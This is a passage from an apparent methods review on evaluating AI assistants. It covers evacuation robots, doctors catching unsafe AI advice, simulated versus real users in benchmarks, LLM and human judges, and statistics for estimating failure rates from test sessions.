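A later paper, *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*, gives fuller results from a preregistered study, in which the researchers recorded their plan in advance. They repeated a physical evacuation experiment in virtual reality. In both settings, people followed a robot to a room and read an article until a fire alarm sounded, and the robot then tried to lead them to a distant exit instead of closer, familiar ones. Choice of exit, evacuation time and trust in the robot matched closely between the two settings. This is the best evidence so far that a headset can succeed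 where the screen failed, but it mainly concerns whether people accept an odd choice of exit. It doesn't settle whether they forgive an earlier mistake as readily in a headset as in a real corridor.

In UC Merced's *How I AI*, an undated interview, Holbrook says that in one study more than half the participants delayed leaving because a robot told them to stay. He adds that people were significantly more likely to follow humanoid robots than mechanical-looking ones. The interview gives no sample sizes, so the reliability of these findings is hard to judge. If they hold up, developers should be careful about giving an emergency assistant a humanlike appearance.

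In *Red or blue door* (2024), 75 people searched a virtual maze with an autonomous drone whose advice they could take or ignore. So few took it that the researchers could not carry out their planned analysis. People may have relied on the drone less than they would in an evacuation because the task imitated a military search. Still, the result suggests that wearing a headset does not by itself make people follow advice, and it is a reason not to assume that every user will over-rely on every assistant.

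Some robot designers have responded by giving the robot a smaller role. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) lists overtrust, along with legal and ethical concerns, among the reasons for evacuation robots to keep out of people's way instead of guiding them. Similarly, an assistant on smart glasses could report a fire on the stove and let the cook choose which door to use. Testers could compare this version with one that recommends a door in the same virtual fire, including cases where the recommended door is the wrong one.

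### Doctors who receive dangerous advice

Evacuees usually can't check what a robot tells them, but doctors can often check the advice they get. Two recent experiments, neither in virtual reality, tested how well doctors catch bad advice. One took place in a physical mock-up of an intensive-care unit and the other in a simulated clinic on a website.

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) gave 38 doctors a mannequin, a bedside monitor and a nurse played by a researcher. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then displayed advice that the researchers had written but presented as an AI's. For two of the six patients, the advice was a severe overdose or underdose. The doctors could change their doses,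 and also said whether they would stop the advice if a machine were about to carry it out.

The doctors stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe advice and 29 per cent of the safe advice. The abstract compares 92 per cent with 29, but this is uneven because only the higher figure includes doctors who asked for a senior or second opinion without stopping the advice. Many would have asked anyway, since they did so in 40 per cent of cases before seeing any advice. At the 83 per cent rate, about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations would have gone ahead. In one case per doctor, the nurse also followed a script arguing for the unsafe advice, and persuaded two of the 38 doctors, both junior, to let it through.

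Several features of the study made the bad advice easier to catch. The doses were extreme, nobody had to hurry, and the doctors knew that the system had not been tried on patients in real time. They had also written down their own doses before the advice appeared. A cook with a burning pan faces the danger and the advice at the same time, and has no earlier decision to compare the advice with. Testers could add a version in which the advice appears before people decide, to see how much deciding first protects them.

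Explanations seem to have helped doctors little. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, analysed the gaze of the 19 doctors whose eye-tracking worked. These doctors looked at the AI screen more often when its advice was unsafe (962 fixations on average, against 704), but not clearly more often at the explanations beside the advice, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest difference there. The doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness also did not match how much they had looked at them, so a tester who relied on a questionnaire could wrongly conclude that an explanation had helped a doctor catch unsafe advice.

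The web-based study, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), measured over-reliance differently. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients played by a language model. A diagnostic assistant listened to every consultation but displayed its suggestions in only some of them. When its leading suggestions were wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis agreed with them in 55.8 per cent of consultations where the doctor could see them and 38.8 per cent where the doctor could not.

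The hidden suggestions show how often doctors make the same mistake unaided. The assistant accounts for at most 17 of the 55.8 percentage points, and even that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Without the hidden suggestions, a tester might have blamed the assistant for the full 55.8. The assistant also helped doctors include the correct diagnosis among their top three, which they did in an estimated 74.6 per cent of assisted consultations and 62.3 per cent of the others. They had no reference books or other aids in either. The cases were deliberately hard, the assistant ran on models from 2024, and the company that makes it is among the listed affiliations. The same method would work in the kitchen, where the assistant's emergency directions could run silently for half the cooks so that the tester can see how many would have chosen the wrong door by themselves.

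### Why most alarms may be false

In all these experiments, emergencies or bad advice come up far more often than in ordinary life. This hardly matters when testing whether a failure can happen, but it can make an assistant look much more reliable than it is.

Suppose that in the invented example a wearer has an emergency on one day in 1,000. The assistant detects 95 per cent of emergencies and wrongly starts its emergency mode on 1 per cent of the other days. A tester measures the same rates in 1,000 virtual sessions, each representing one day, and half of the sessions contain an emergency.

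| | 1,000 days of wear | 1,000 test sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | 1 | 500 |
| Real emergencies detected | 0.95 | 475 |
| Days or sessions without an emergency | 999 | 500 |
| False activations | 9.99 | 5 |
| Share of activations that are real | 0.95 / 10.94 = about 9% | 475 / 480 = about 99% |

The assistant performs equally well in both columns. In the test, almost every activation is for a real fire, while at home about ten out of eleven activations are false. Even if the assistant detected every emergency, only about 9 per cent of its activations at home would be real. Cutting false activations to a tenth would raise that share to about 49 per cent.

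The doctors' figures also depend on how common unsafe advice is. A third of the recommendations they saw were unsafe, as were about 59 per cent of those they stopped. If only one recommendation in 100 were unsafe and the doctors behaved as before, only about 3 per cent of those they stopped would be unsafe. In practice they would probably check less carefully and let more of the unsafe advice through. The comparison is rough, because sepsis has no agreed correct dose and a doctor may have good reason to reject advice that the researchers called safe.

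The burden on an emergency service depends on how many devices are in use. With 100,000 wearers, the hypothetical assistant would detect 95 real emergencies a day and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Emergency call handlers have already faced this problem on a small scale with Apple's crash detection, which has placed false calls from the devices of roller-coaster riders, skiers and snowmobilers. These activities are common and resemble a crash closely enough to trigger the feature.

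To be 95 per cent confident that the emergency mode starts falsely on fewer than one day in 1,000, a tester would need about 3,000 ordinary days without a false activation. That is too long for anyone to spend in a headset, but recordings of everyday wear are suitable for this part of the test because the wearer has nothing to react to until the emergency mode starts. The recordings should include days with unusual but harmless events, such as a barbecue or a trip to an amusement park.

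The headset is more useful for testing how the wearer responds to an alarm. Suppose the assistant gives the wearer 20 seconds to cancel before it calls for help. If people cancelled nine out of ten false alarms and no real ones, about half of its calls would be genuine. A virtual kitchen can show whether people manage to cancel in time with greasy hands and the extractor fan running, and whether someone who has cancelled three false alarms also cancels a fourth alarm when the pan is on fire.

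## Replacing participants with simulated users

People tire and learn from one run to the next, so developers often replace the person in the headset with a simulated user. The simulated user starts every run afresh, and nobody gets hurt or feels sick. Zheng and colleagues put each assistant in their benchmark through 1,620 episodes, or more than 27,000 in total for the 17 assistants in the main comparison. If each episode took five minutes, people would have needed about 2,300 hours in a headset.

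Simulation can be slow, though. *ProPerSim* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) simulated people living at home with an assistant that learned from their ratings. Simulating fourteen days for one resident took about ten days on a high-end graphics processor and cost about $30 in fees for other companies' models.

### How a program plays the cook

Interactive Visual Gym, which Zheng and colleagues published in November 2026, simulates the user with a language model that can also interpret images. The model's instructions give it a persona to imitate, with skill, trust in AI, working speed and tolerance of interruptions each set to one of three levels. The assistant receives the user's working speed and tolerance of interruptions, as it might from a settings page, but has to infer her skill and trust from her behaviour.

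The simulated user acts through a queue of everyday-language commands, such as "go to the nearest pan", which the simulator carries out in order. At each turn, the model behind it can keep, extend or replace the queue, and can also speak to the assistant. The model works partly from a written description of the scene, so it doesn't have to identify the pan visually.

The researchers also plan events that begin at set points in the task. The cook may skip a step, put raw fish on the plate, ask how long the rice has been cooking, ask the assistant to tell her when the potato is done, or announce that she wants lettuce with her fish and chips. When a planned error begins, the framework takes over her action queue, so the mistake will happen unless the assistant prevents it. The model playing the cook receives a private description of the mistake and an instruction not to give any hints. A high-trust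 user accepts the assistant's first correct warning, while a low-trust user also wants to check for herself. Once she accepts, she regains control of her actions and can correct the mistake.

This method reliably stages an error, but the simulated cook knows she is making one. A real cook who serves raw fish probably thinks it is done, and has no private note to compare with the assistant's warning. The method is therefore little help in testing whether people can tell a correct warning from a mistaken one.

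In the invented kitchen, a tester could write a persona for a skilled cook who dislikes interruptions, and have her drop the tea towel against the burner just after the steak goes in. The tester could then repeat the scene with a cook who has little trust in the assistant, to see whether it explains its warning or only repeats it.

The assistant does not see the planned events or the user's queue. In the cooking scenes, most assistants received the recipe, the conversation and the eight latest views of the kitchen, each shown from both the cook's viewpoint and above. Smart glasses can't provide the view from above, so these results may overstate how well the assistants would perform in the field. These assistants also received maps and notes on nearby objects in the household scenes, and the last two screenshots in the phone scenes.

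The benchmark pairs each of its 105 cases with three personas, making 315 scenarios: 150 in cooking, 75 in household tasks and 90 in changing phone settings. The cases contain 251 planned errors, 88 questions and 29 requests for a later alert, but only three changes of plan. The benchmark therefore tests thoroughly whether an assistant catches users' errors, but hardly tests whether it can adapt when users change their minds, an obvious situation in which it could misread their intent.

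### How often the tasks got done

The table gives the percentage of tasks finished in time with six of the assistants. A user finishes in time if she takes no more than twice as long as an error-free run, after an allowance for the planned events. "Fixed" means the two-tick delay, and "real" means each assistant's measured delay. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average over the three settings, at 53.5 per cent, effectively tied with Gemini 4 Argon at 53.4 per cent.

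| Assistant | Cooking, fixed delay | Cooking, real delay | Household, fixed delay | Household, real delay | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60.9 | 33.1 | 15.6 | 12.9 | 83.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 57.1 | 31.8 | 14.2 | 5.3 | 89.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.4 | 29.8 | 14.7 | 10.7 | 78.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42.9 | 30.0 | 15.6 | 8.0 | 87.4 |
| Muse Glimmer | 40.7 | 42.7 | 12.4 | 9.3 | 44.1 |
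| GPT-6 Astra | 40.2 | 28.4 | 10.7 | 8.0 | 90.4 |

Success rates varied widely around the average. The leading models nearly always got users through a phone menu in time but rarely got them through tidying a flat. Some of the failures were tasks that users finished late. In a separate check with an older assistant, Gemini 3.7 Flash, users finished 21.1 per cent of the cooking tasks in time but 52.2 per cent eventually.

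Counting the real delay almost halved Gemini 4 Argon's cooking score. The model took 6.5 seconds on average to respond, and by then the cook had often moved on. In one household run, another model told the user to fetch a plate that she had picked up while it was composing the instruction. Muse Glimmer, an open model from Meta, responded in 1.5 seconds and rose from fifth place to first. But Muse Glimmer ran on the researchers' own hardware, while requests to Claude Opus 5.5 went through an outside service and sometimes waited in a queue.

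Muse Glimmer's lead also shows that completing a task can reveal little about the quality of the advice. With real delays, only 28.5 per cent of its remarks in the kitchen passed a check for factual accuracy, compared with 65.3 per cent of Gemini 4 Argon's. The simulated cook may have managed because it had an accurate description of the kitchen and could ignore false statements. A real cook looking away from the pan might believe them.

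The other assistants in the main comparison were Gemini 3.8 Live, GPT-Realtime 2.1, Qwen3.8-27B, Molmo2-8B, InternVideo3-8B, Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, Inkling, MiniCPM-o 4.5, Qwen3-Omni-30B, Proact-VL and StreamingVLM. Zheng and colleagues did not test two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so 53.5 per cent may not be the best score that current assistants can reach.

The scores also depend on which model simulates the user. When the researchers kept the assistant the same and changed only the simulated cook, in-time success was 28.9 per cent with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 23.3 with GPT-6 Astra, 21.1 with Gemini 3.7 Flash and 2.2 with the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B. They suspect that small models struggle to follow the long instructions. A developer who saw only the Qwen result might try to fix the assistant when the problem was the simulated cook.

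### Forty-five people at a keyboard

To check their method, Zheng and colleagues had 45 people play the cooking game without headsets, in a web browser on their own computers. They moved the cook with a keyboard and typed messages to the assistant. Each person played four episodes alone and then nine with three unnamed assistants, ranking the assistants after each round of three. The assistants included GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and most were older than those in the benchmark.

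The study tested the benchmark's quality score, for which two language models judge each remark on accuracy, relevance, usefulness, brevity and respect for what the user wants. A false statement reduces the remark's score to zero. The assistant a participant preferred also had the higher score in 78.5 per cent of comparisons, where guessing would give 50. This is good evidence for the score but not for the simulated users, because the researchers calculated these scores from the participants' own sessions. Whether simulated and real cooks would rank the same assistants in the same order remains untested.

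A separate analysis compared the behaviour of real and simulated cooks, using a measure that runs from 0 to 1:

similarity = 1 − |x − y| / (|x| + |y|)

Here x is a figure for people and y is the same figure for simulated users. People made 0.39 remarks per 100 ticks and simulated users made 16.10, so the similarity is 1 − 15.71 / 16.49, or about 0.05. For the persona traits, x and y are each a difference between two groups, such as how much more often distrustful users dispute what the assistant tells them than trusting users do. An arrow in the table separates the two groups.

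| Behaviour | People | Simulated users | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remarks per 100 ticks | 0.39 | 16.10 | 0.05 |
| Replies to the assistant within ten ticks | 2% | 79% | 0.05 |
| Remarks disputing the assistant: high → low trust | 8.7% → 30.1% | 9.3% → 36.7% | 0.88 |
| Remarks asking for guidance: wants every step → wants few interruptions | 47.9% → 20.8% | 44.1% → 17.9% | 0.98 |
| Efficiency: cautious → faster users | 73.7% → 76.0% | 9.9% → 11.5% | 0.82 |

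The result for interruptions is the most convincing, because participants stated their preference before they played. For trust, a language model helped sort people into groups by reading their conversations afterwards, so anyone who argued with the assistant was more likely to count as distrustful. This makes the match on disagreement partly circular. The last row shows a weakness of the measure. Simulated users score 0.82 because speed made little difference in either population, even though they were far less efficient than people at either speed, probably in part because of their planned mistakes.

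The gap in how much users talk matters more for finding failures. Measuring time in the same way for both narrows it, but the simulated user still makes 30 times as many remarks as people do (11.70 against 0.39). The researchers suggest that it talks so much because the framework repeatedly prompts it to decide whether to speak. Nearly a quarter of its remarks announced what it was about to do, compared with about 1 per cent of people's. An assistant that hears "I'm just popping out to answer the phone" has less to work out than one that must notice an empty kitchen, so a talkative simulated cook could hide failures caused by missing context. But the participants may have been unusually quiet because they needed the keyboard to cook, whereas someone wearing smart glasses can talk with her hands full.

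The researchers also checked whether their planned errors resemble real ones. People playing 55 episodes without help made 112 mistakes of the planned kinds, most often preparing an ingredient wrongly (42) or leaving food to cook unattended (20). Another 51 behaviours were not on the researchers' list. Of these, 30 were trouble with the controls, which would not happen in a real kitchen, though a headset would bring different problems. In nine more, the player put food on to cook and forgot to turn on the heat, an ordinary kitchen mistake that was missing from the list until people made it.

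### Believable users and accurate ones

*Design and Evaluation of Generative Agent-based Platform for Human-Assistant Interaction Research* makes more ambitious use of simulated users. Its platform, GIDEA, re-ran ten published studies of how people interact with assistants, without human participants. The researchers wrote personas to match the people in each original study, and GPT-4o played both the users and the assistants in text. GPT-4o then summarised the original and simulated findings as answers to the same 25 research questions. The paired answers averaged 0.88 on a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match.

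That figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the score for deliberately wrong answers. Two summaries by the same model on the same question would probably look alike even if they disagreed on important details. Some of the original papers may also have been in GPT-4o's training data. In one case, the researchers gave the simulated interviewer the themes that the original study had found, and it asked the simulated users about them, so it's unsurprising that the same themes came back.

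In one study, people had rated eight situations in which an assistant speaks up unasked, and simulated users gave the same median rating in seven. They matched people less closely on an assistant that interrupts a conversation to settle a disagreement. People had ranked this as the most invasive of nine situations, while the simulated users ranked it sixth and considered it more useful than people did.

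Simulated users did worse still when they had to act and not just give opinions. In a re-run of a study on when people will talk to a smart speaker, they agreed to talk extremely often while asleep or washing, but much less often while resting or doing chores. When they set up rules for a smart home, 70 per cent of their instructions were direct commands, compared with 44 per cent of people's, so they spent less of their time testing and correcting the rules. The platform's average similarity scores were also lower for Wizard of Oz studies (0.82) than for interview studies (0.91). A tester could reasonably ask simulated users which kinds of warning sound intrusive, but would need a real cook to find out whether she would answer one with her hands full.

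Kim and colleagues instead asked whether their simulated residents seemed believable. They wrote 32 personas based on five standard personality traits. Every two and a half minutes, the assistant decided whether to make a suggestion, and the resident rated the decision on four points: content, frequency, timing, and tone and safety. Over 14 simulated days, the assistant's average rating rose from about 2.2 to 3.3 out of 4, and its suggestions fell from about 24 an hour to six.

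Ten graduate students gave the simulated residents' daily routines 8.25 out of 10 for naturalness, and three judged 90.54 per cent of the residents' ratings of the assistant's suggestions reasonable. Kim and colleagues conclude that the residents evaluate suggestions about as well as people do. These results don't establish that, because no person lived with the assistant and rated the same suggestions. A routine can also look natural and still differ from what anybody would do. The residents' activities last ten to 30 minutes, since shorter ones looked artificial in a pilot study. That is suitable for testing a book recommendation after coffee, but not the response to an emergency such as a pan fire, which would be over before the next activity began.

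### Users who make the test too easy

The best direct comparisons of real and simulated users come from customer service by text chat, a very different setting from a kitchen. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on the same 165 airline and shopping tasks, carried out with an AI agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 per cent with simulated users. With most of the general-purpose models acting as users, the agent looked better than it did with people.

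Zhou and colleagues describe testing with simulated users as an "easy mode". Simulated customers tended to give all the details at the start, stay polite and try another approach when something went wrong. Real customers shared less and sometimes got angry. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49 per cent of its messages were polite, compared with 15 per cent of people's, and 1 per cent were short, compared with 29 per cent. More capable models were not reliably more lifelike, and neither were four models that other teams had trained to imitate users. Instructions based on the study's findings made one simulated customer behave more like real ones in some respects, but lowered its overall realism score from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

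A simulated user can also make a test too hard. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated shoppers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. On tasks where the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded with 30.8 per cent of the American participants. Chance explains part of this result, since tasks selected for five failures in a row will include some that the agent failed by bad luck. The simulation's average error in predicting the agent's success was also larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English (20.3 percentage points) than for speakers of Standard American English (11.7).

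Conversations with simulated users tended to fail for different reasons than conversations with real users. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind. They traced 62.2 per cent of the failures with real users to something the user did, such as misunderstanding the task or doing only part of it, compared with 40.0 per cent of the failures with simulated users. The agent alone was responsible for 24.5 per cent of the failures with real users and 48.9 per cent of those with simulated users. Developers who tested only with simulated users would tend to fix the agent's mistakes and neglect real users' confusion.

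### Dividing the work

Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing systems broadly in simulation and then having people do a smaller set of tasks, both easy and hard, to see whether the ranking and main conclusions hold. For an assistant that watches a kitchen, people should do the smaller set in a headset, where they can look away from the pan, fail to hear a warning or reach for the wrong handle.

Simulated users are the better choice for covering many conditions. In the invented kitchen, they could run all 72 combinations instead of a selection of nine. They also suit regression tests, which check that an update has not broken something that used to work. The tester needs to keep the model that plays the cook, its instructions and the planned events the same between versions, or a change in the simulated cook may look like a change in the assistant. Each version also needs more than one run.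 Under identical conditions with real delays, Claude Opus 5.5 finished 25.3, 32.0 and 38.0 per cent of the cooking tasks in its three runs, so a drop of five points after an update could easily be chance.

Testing for surprise, stress and trust requires people in headsets. An event cannot surprise the tester who planned it, and the error of forgetting to turn on the heat appeared only with real players. Stress is largely missing from the simulations. GIDEA acknowledges that its simulated users have no emotional state or mental load and face no background noise, and the personas in Interactive Visual Gym have no setting for fear.

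Another problem is that the tester sets how much the simulated cook trusts the assistant before the run begins, so the tester cannot learn from the run how much trust the assistant earns or loses. The cook will lose patience with false alarms only if her instructions allow it. In the mock fire, people followed a robot through smoke minutes after watching it get lost, and it is unlikely that anyone would have written a persona who did that.

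The scenes that people try in headsets should include some that the assistant passed in simulation. If testers recheck only the failures, they will miss scenes that the assistant passed only because the simulated cook was too cooperative. When a participant does something unplanned, such as hanging a tea towel over the camera to keep grease off it, the tester can add it to the planned events and run it with every simulated cook from then on.

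## Judging and counting failures

A session log records what the assistant said and what the participant did, but not whether the run failed. Testers can leave that decision to a fixed rule, an expert, the participant or a language model. These judges disagree fairly often, so a failure rate means little unless the tester reports who or what judged the runs.

### Rules on the world state

A simulator can apply rules automatically because it tracks the true state of every object. Zheng and colleagues break each task into conditions on the scene graph, such as the right dishes being inside the dishwasher, so the engine can confirm the result however the user reached it. If a simulated cook asks the assistant to tell her when the potato is done, the engine uses the potato's state to determine when an alert would be on time. The benchmark also separates detecting a mistake from preventing it.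 Prevention counts only if the assistant speaks while the mistake can still be avoided and persuades the user to change course. In the invented kitchen, an assistant that mentions the tea towel but doesn't get the cook to move it has detected the problem without preventing it.

Rules take little effort to apply and are consistent, but they cover only what somebody thought to write down. Many check only how a run ended. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) notes that tests of AI agents that operate computers often ignore how the agent reached the final state. A kitchen rule that checks for a cooked steak and a burner turned off would pass a run in which the assistant's advice led the cook to burn her hand.

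Adding rules to a checker can create new errors. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a checker with eight rules caught every fault of four types but none of two others. The researchers then added a rule that required certain steps in a certain order. It caught all 50 faults of one of the missed types and raised no false alarms on clean runs, but it also flagged 27 of 47 other agent runs that the original checker had passed. Rules like this may reject an unusual but valid way of doing the task.

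### Experts and language models

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of judge on 1,302 runs by AI agents using websites. Six experts decided whether each run had succeeded. The benchmarks' own rules recognised only 55.9 per cent of the runs that the experts considered successful, so they understated how well the agents did. A judge based on GPT-4o recognised 83.1 per cent, but about 30 per cent of the runs it called successful had failed according to the experts.

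The model judges were much worse at detecting side effects, such as an agent buying things nobody had asked for. When GPT-4o mini flagged a run for side effects, the experts agreed only about 7 per cent of the time. Current models probably do better, but a tester should check their detection of side effects separately, because a task that otherwise went well can still have them, such as a towel left against a burner.

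Experts disagree with each other too. When a second expert judged some of the runs in the study by Lù and colleagues, the two agreed on success in 89.3 per cent of cases. The nine graduate students in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) agreed in 88.4 per cent of paired judgements. Both teams settled disagreements by discussion. Because raters disagreed on roughly one run in nine, a difference of two percentage points between assistants could easily result from the choice of raters.

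Raters can also check whether a run was a fair test. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts gave separate verdicts on whether the agent had completed the task and whether the simulated user had behaved plausibly. They had the same information as the model judge but did not see its verdicts. Testers could exclude a kitchen session in which the headset lost track of the cook's hands. They should write the exclusion rules beforehand, or they may be tempted to exclude mainly the sessions that make the assistant look bad.

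Testers who use a model judge usually compare its verdicts with a sample of human ones, report high agreement, and then analyse all the judge's verdicts as if people had given them. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) used simulated comparisons to show that statistical tests on raw judge scores often find a difference where none exists. For most measures of agreement on rating scales, this risk was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers call "almost perfect". With pass-or-fail verdicts, higher agreement reduced the risk but did not remove it. For example, a judge that slightly favours long answers can agree with people on most runs and still bias every comparison towards the assistant that writes longer answers.

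Arawjo recommends a correction called prediction-powered inference. People judge a random sample of the runs, and the tester uses the difference between their verdicts and the model's to correct the overall figure. In its simplest form:

corrected rate = model's rate on all runs + (people's rate on the sample − model's rate on the sample)

Suppose a model judge marks 10 per cent of 1,000 simulated kitchen runs as failures. In a random sample of 100 of those runs, people find 14 failures and the model finds 9. The corrected rate adds the difference, giving 10 + (14 − 9) = 15 per cent. The margin of error has to reflect the small human sample, and Arawjo's software reports no statistics with fewer than 15 human verdicts. The sample must be random, because a tester who picks the clearest runs will overestimate the judge's accuracy.

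### When people disagree with the automatic verdict

Simulated tests of self-driving cars often count a run as a failure if the car leaves its lane. Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues (2024), in *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?*, asked 50 people to rate the safety of such runs from 1 (very unsafe) to 5 (very safe). Each participant watched runs with and without obstacles in two simulators, first on an ordinary screen, then in a headset from outside the car, and then in the headset from the driver's seat.

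People generally rated the runs that passed as safer than those that failed, but the ratings overlapped a lot. In a random pair of one failed run and one passed run, the failed run would have the higher safety rating about 34 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. If the pass/fail rule were unrelated to people's judgement, this figure would be 50 per cent.

One reason for the disagreement is that the rule takes no account of what the car might hit. People rated failed runs with obstacles as much less safe than failed runs without them. One participant called a run unsafe but not very unsafe because the car had only driven onto grass, where nothing threatened it. Among passed runs, obstacles made no statistically clear difference in the ratings (p = 0.06). The rule can also pass dangerous driving. Birchler and colleagues give the examples of a car that runs a red light without leaving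 its lane and one that ignores a speed bump and heads for solid posts at 50 kilometres an hour.

Participants in one simulator also rated the drive as safer when they repeated it with a keyboard that controlled the car's speed (p = 0.013), although the car still steered itself and could still crash. Some may have avoided danger by slowing down, but one said that just being able to control the car when needed made the drive feel safer. Familiarity could also have raised the ratings, because the runs with speed control came after the others in that simulator.

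Wearing the headset made little difference to the ratings (p = 0.16), and the paper is inconsistent about whether the headset made the runs seem more or less safe. A screen may therefore be good enough for judging a recording, even if the original participant needed a headset. The sample was narrow, since 37 of the 50 participants had a background in computer science. The statistical tests treated each person's many ratings as independent, so the p-values look more conclusive than they are.

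In the invented kitchen, the cook is the best judge of whether an alarm was annoying or confusing, while the world state shows whether anything was burning. If several cooks feel unsafe in runs that pass the rule, the tester should look for a danger the rule doesn't cover.

### The chance of seeing a failure

Once the verdicts are settled, the tester can work out how likely a study is to reveal a given failure. If the failure affects a proportion p of users, each participant has a probability of 1 − p of not experiencing it. The probability that all n participants escape it is (1 − p)^n, so the probability of seeing it at least once is:

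1 − (1 − p)^n

MeasuringU, a usability research firm, uses this formula to help researchers choose sample sizes. With 20 participants, a tester has an 88 per cent chance of seeing a failure that affects 10 per cent of users at least once, but only an 18 per cent chance if it affects 1 per cent of users. To raise the chance to 95 per cent, the tester would need 29 participants for the more common failure and 299 for the rarer one.

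These figures hold only if the judge recognises the failure whenever it happens. If the verdict rule catches only half the cases, a failure that affects 10 per cent of participants is detected in only 5 per cent, and the chance of detecting it at least once among 20 participants drops from 88 to 64 per cent. Improving the rule can therefore raise the chance of detection as much as doubling the number of participants.

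A good scenario also makes failures easier to find by raising p. If the scenario puts a tea towel against the burner in every session, 20 cooks may reveal a problem that would rarely occur at home.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose the assistant gets through n independent sessions without a failure. Its true failure rate may still be above zero, and the tester needs to know how high it could be. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the answer for trials of new medical treatments. An assistant with failure rate p has a probability of (1 − p)^n of producing no failures. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper limit with 95 per cent confidence:

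upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If no failures are recorded in 60 sessions, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 4.9 per cent. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a shortcut for samples of more than 30, which is to divide 3 by the number of cases. For 60 sessions this gives 5 per cent. An assistant that fails in one session out of 100 would get through 60 sessions without a failure more than half the time. If the verdict rule catches only half of all failures, the limit on the true rate rises to about 10 per cent.

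The formula also requires the sessions to be independent, which they are not if the same people come back. A cook who ignores the first alarm will probably ignore the next one too. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, describes the standard correction, called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of sessions per person and ρ is the within-person correlation, which is 0 if one person's sessions are no more alike than different people's, and 1 if each person's sessions always turn out the same. Suppose 20 people each did three of the 60 sessions, and the correlation is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, so the sessions count as about 60 / 2 = 30 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to about 10 per cent. With a correlation of 1, they would count as only 20.

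Kaur warns that putting this reduced number into the formula gives only an approximation, and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary from person to person. For these 60 sessions, that model gives a limit of about 8 per cent, so the approximation is a little too cautious here. The familiar method of adding and subtracting a margin of error doesn't work because the calculated margin is zero when there are no failures. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against such intervals for small or clustered sets of AI test results.

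A test with no failures can't be used to estimate the correlation between sessions with the same person, because every session had the same outcome. The tester has to take the correlation from earlier studies or show how the limit changes with different values. Littenberg and MacLean (2006), in *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, measured how alike patients of the same practice were on 112 characteristics. The median correlation was about 0.02 and the highest was 0.29. Three sessions with one person are probably more alike than three patients who share a practice, so 0.5 is a reasonable cautious assumption.

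Testers should also say what they are counting. Kaur cites Anthropic's documentation for its Claude 2 model, which reported four harmful results from 328 test prompts. The company had sampled five responses to each prompt but counted prompts rather than responses, so readers cannot work out what share of responses was harmful. In the kitchen, a failure rate per session could similarly hide whether the assistant gave one bad warning in a failed session or ten.

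### Weighting by field frequency

A test usually contains far more trouble than ordinary life does, as the earlier calculation of false emergency alarms showed. To estimate how often an assistant will fail in the field, the tester has to weight each type of scenario by how often it occurs there. Software engineers call this set of frequencies an operational profile. Musa (1993) defines it in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* as "a quantitative characterization of how a system will be used".

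Suppose the kitchen assistant fails in 2 per cent of ordinary scenarios, 20 per cent of off-plan scenarios (where the cook departs from the recipe) and 40 per cent of emergencies.

| Scenario | Failure rate | Share of test | Contribution in test | Share of field use | Contribution in field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2% | One third | 0.7 points | 90% | 1.8 points |
| Off-plan | 20% | One third | 6.7 points | 9% | 1.8 points |
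| Emergency | 40% | One third | 13.3 points | 1% | 0.4 points |
| Average | | | about 21% | | 4% |

The same assistant has an average failure rate of 21 per cent in the evenly divided test and 4 per cent in the field mix. The even division is still useful, because a test that copied the field would contain only one emergency in every 100 runs. Testers can divide the runs evenly to find failures, then weight the results to match the field mix.

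They should also publish the separate rates, because an average that counts every failure equally hides differences in harm. Emergencies contribute only a tenth of the failures in the field mix, but a failure during a fire could do more harm than all the others together.

Weighting results by field use can make a test with no failures less reassuring. If the 60 sessions come from 60 different people but only 20 cover ordinary use, the upper limit on the failure rate for ordinary use is about 14 per cent. Ordinary use makes up 90 per cent of the field mix, so the overall failure rate could be as high as 12.5 per cent even if the assistant never failed in the other two types of scenario. The 5 per cent limit applies only if the field has the same mix of scenarios as the test.

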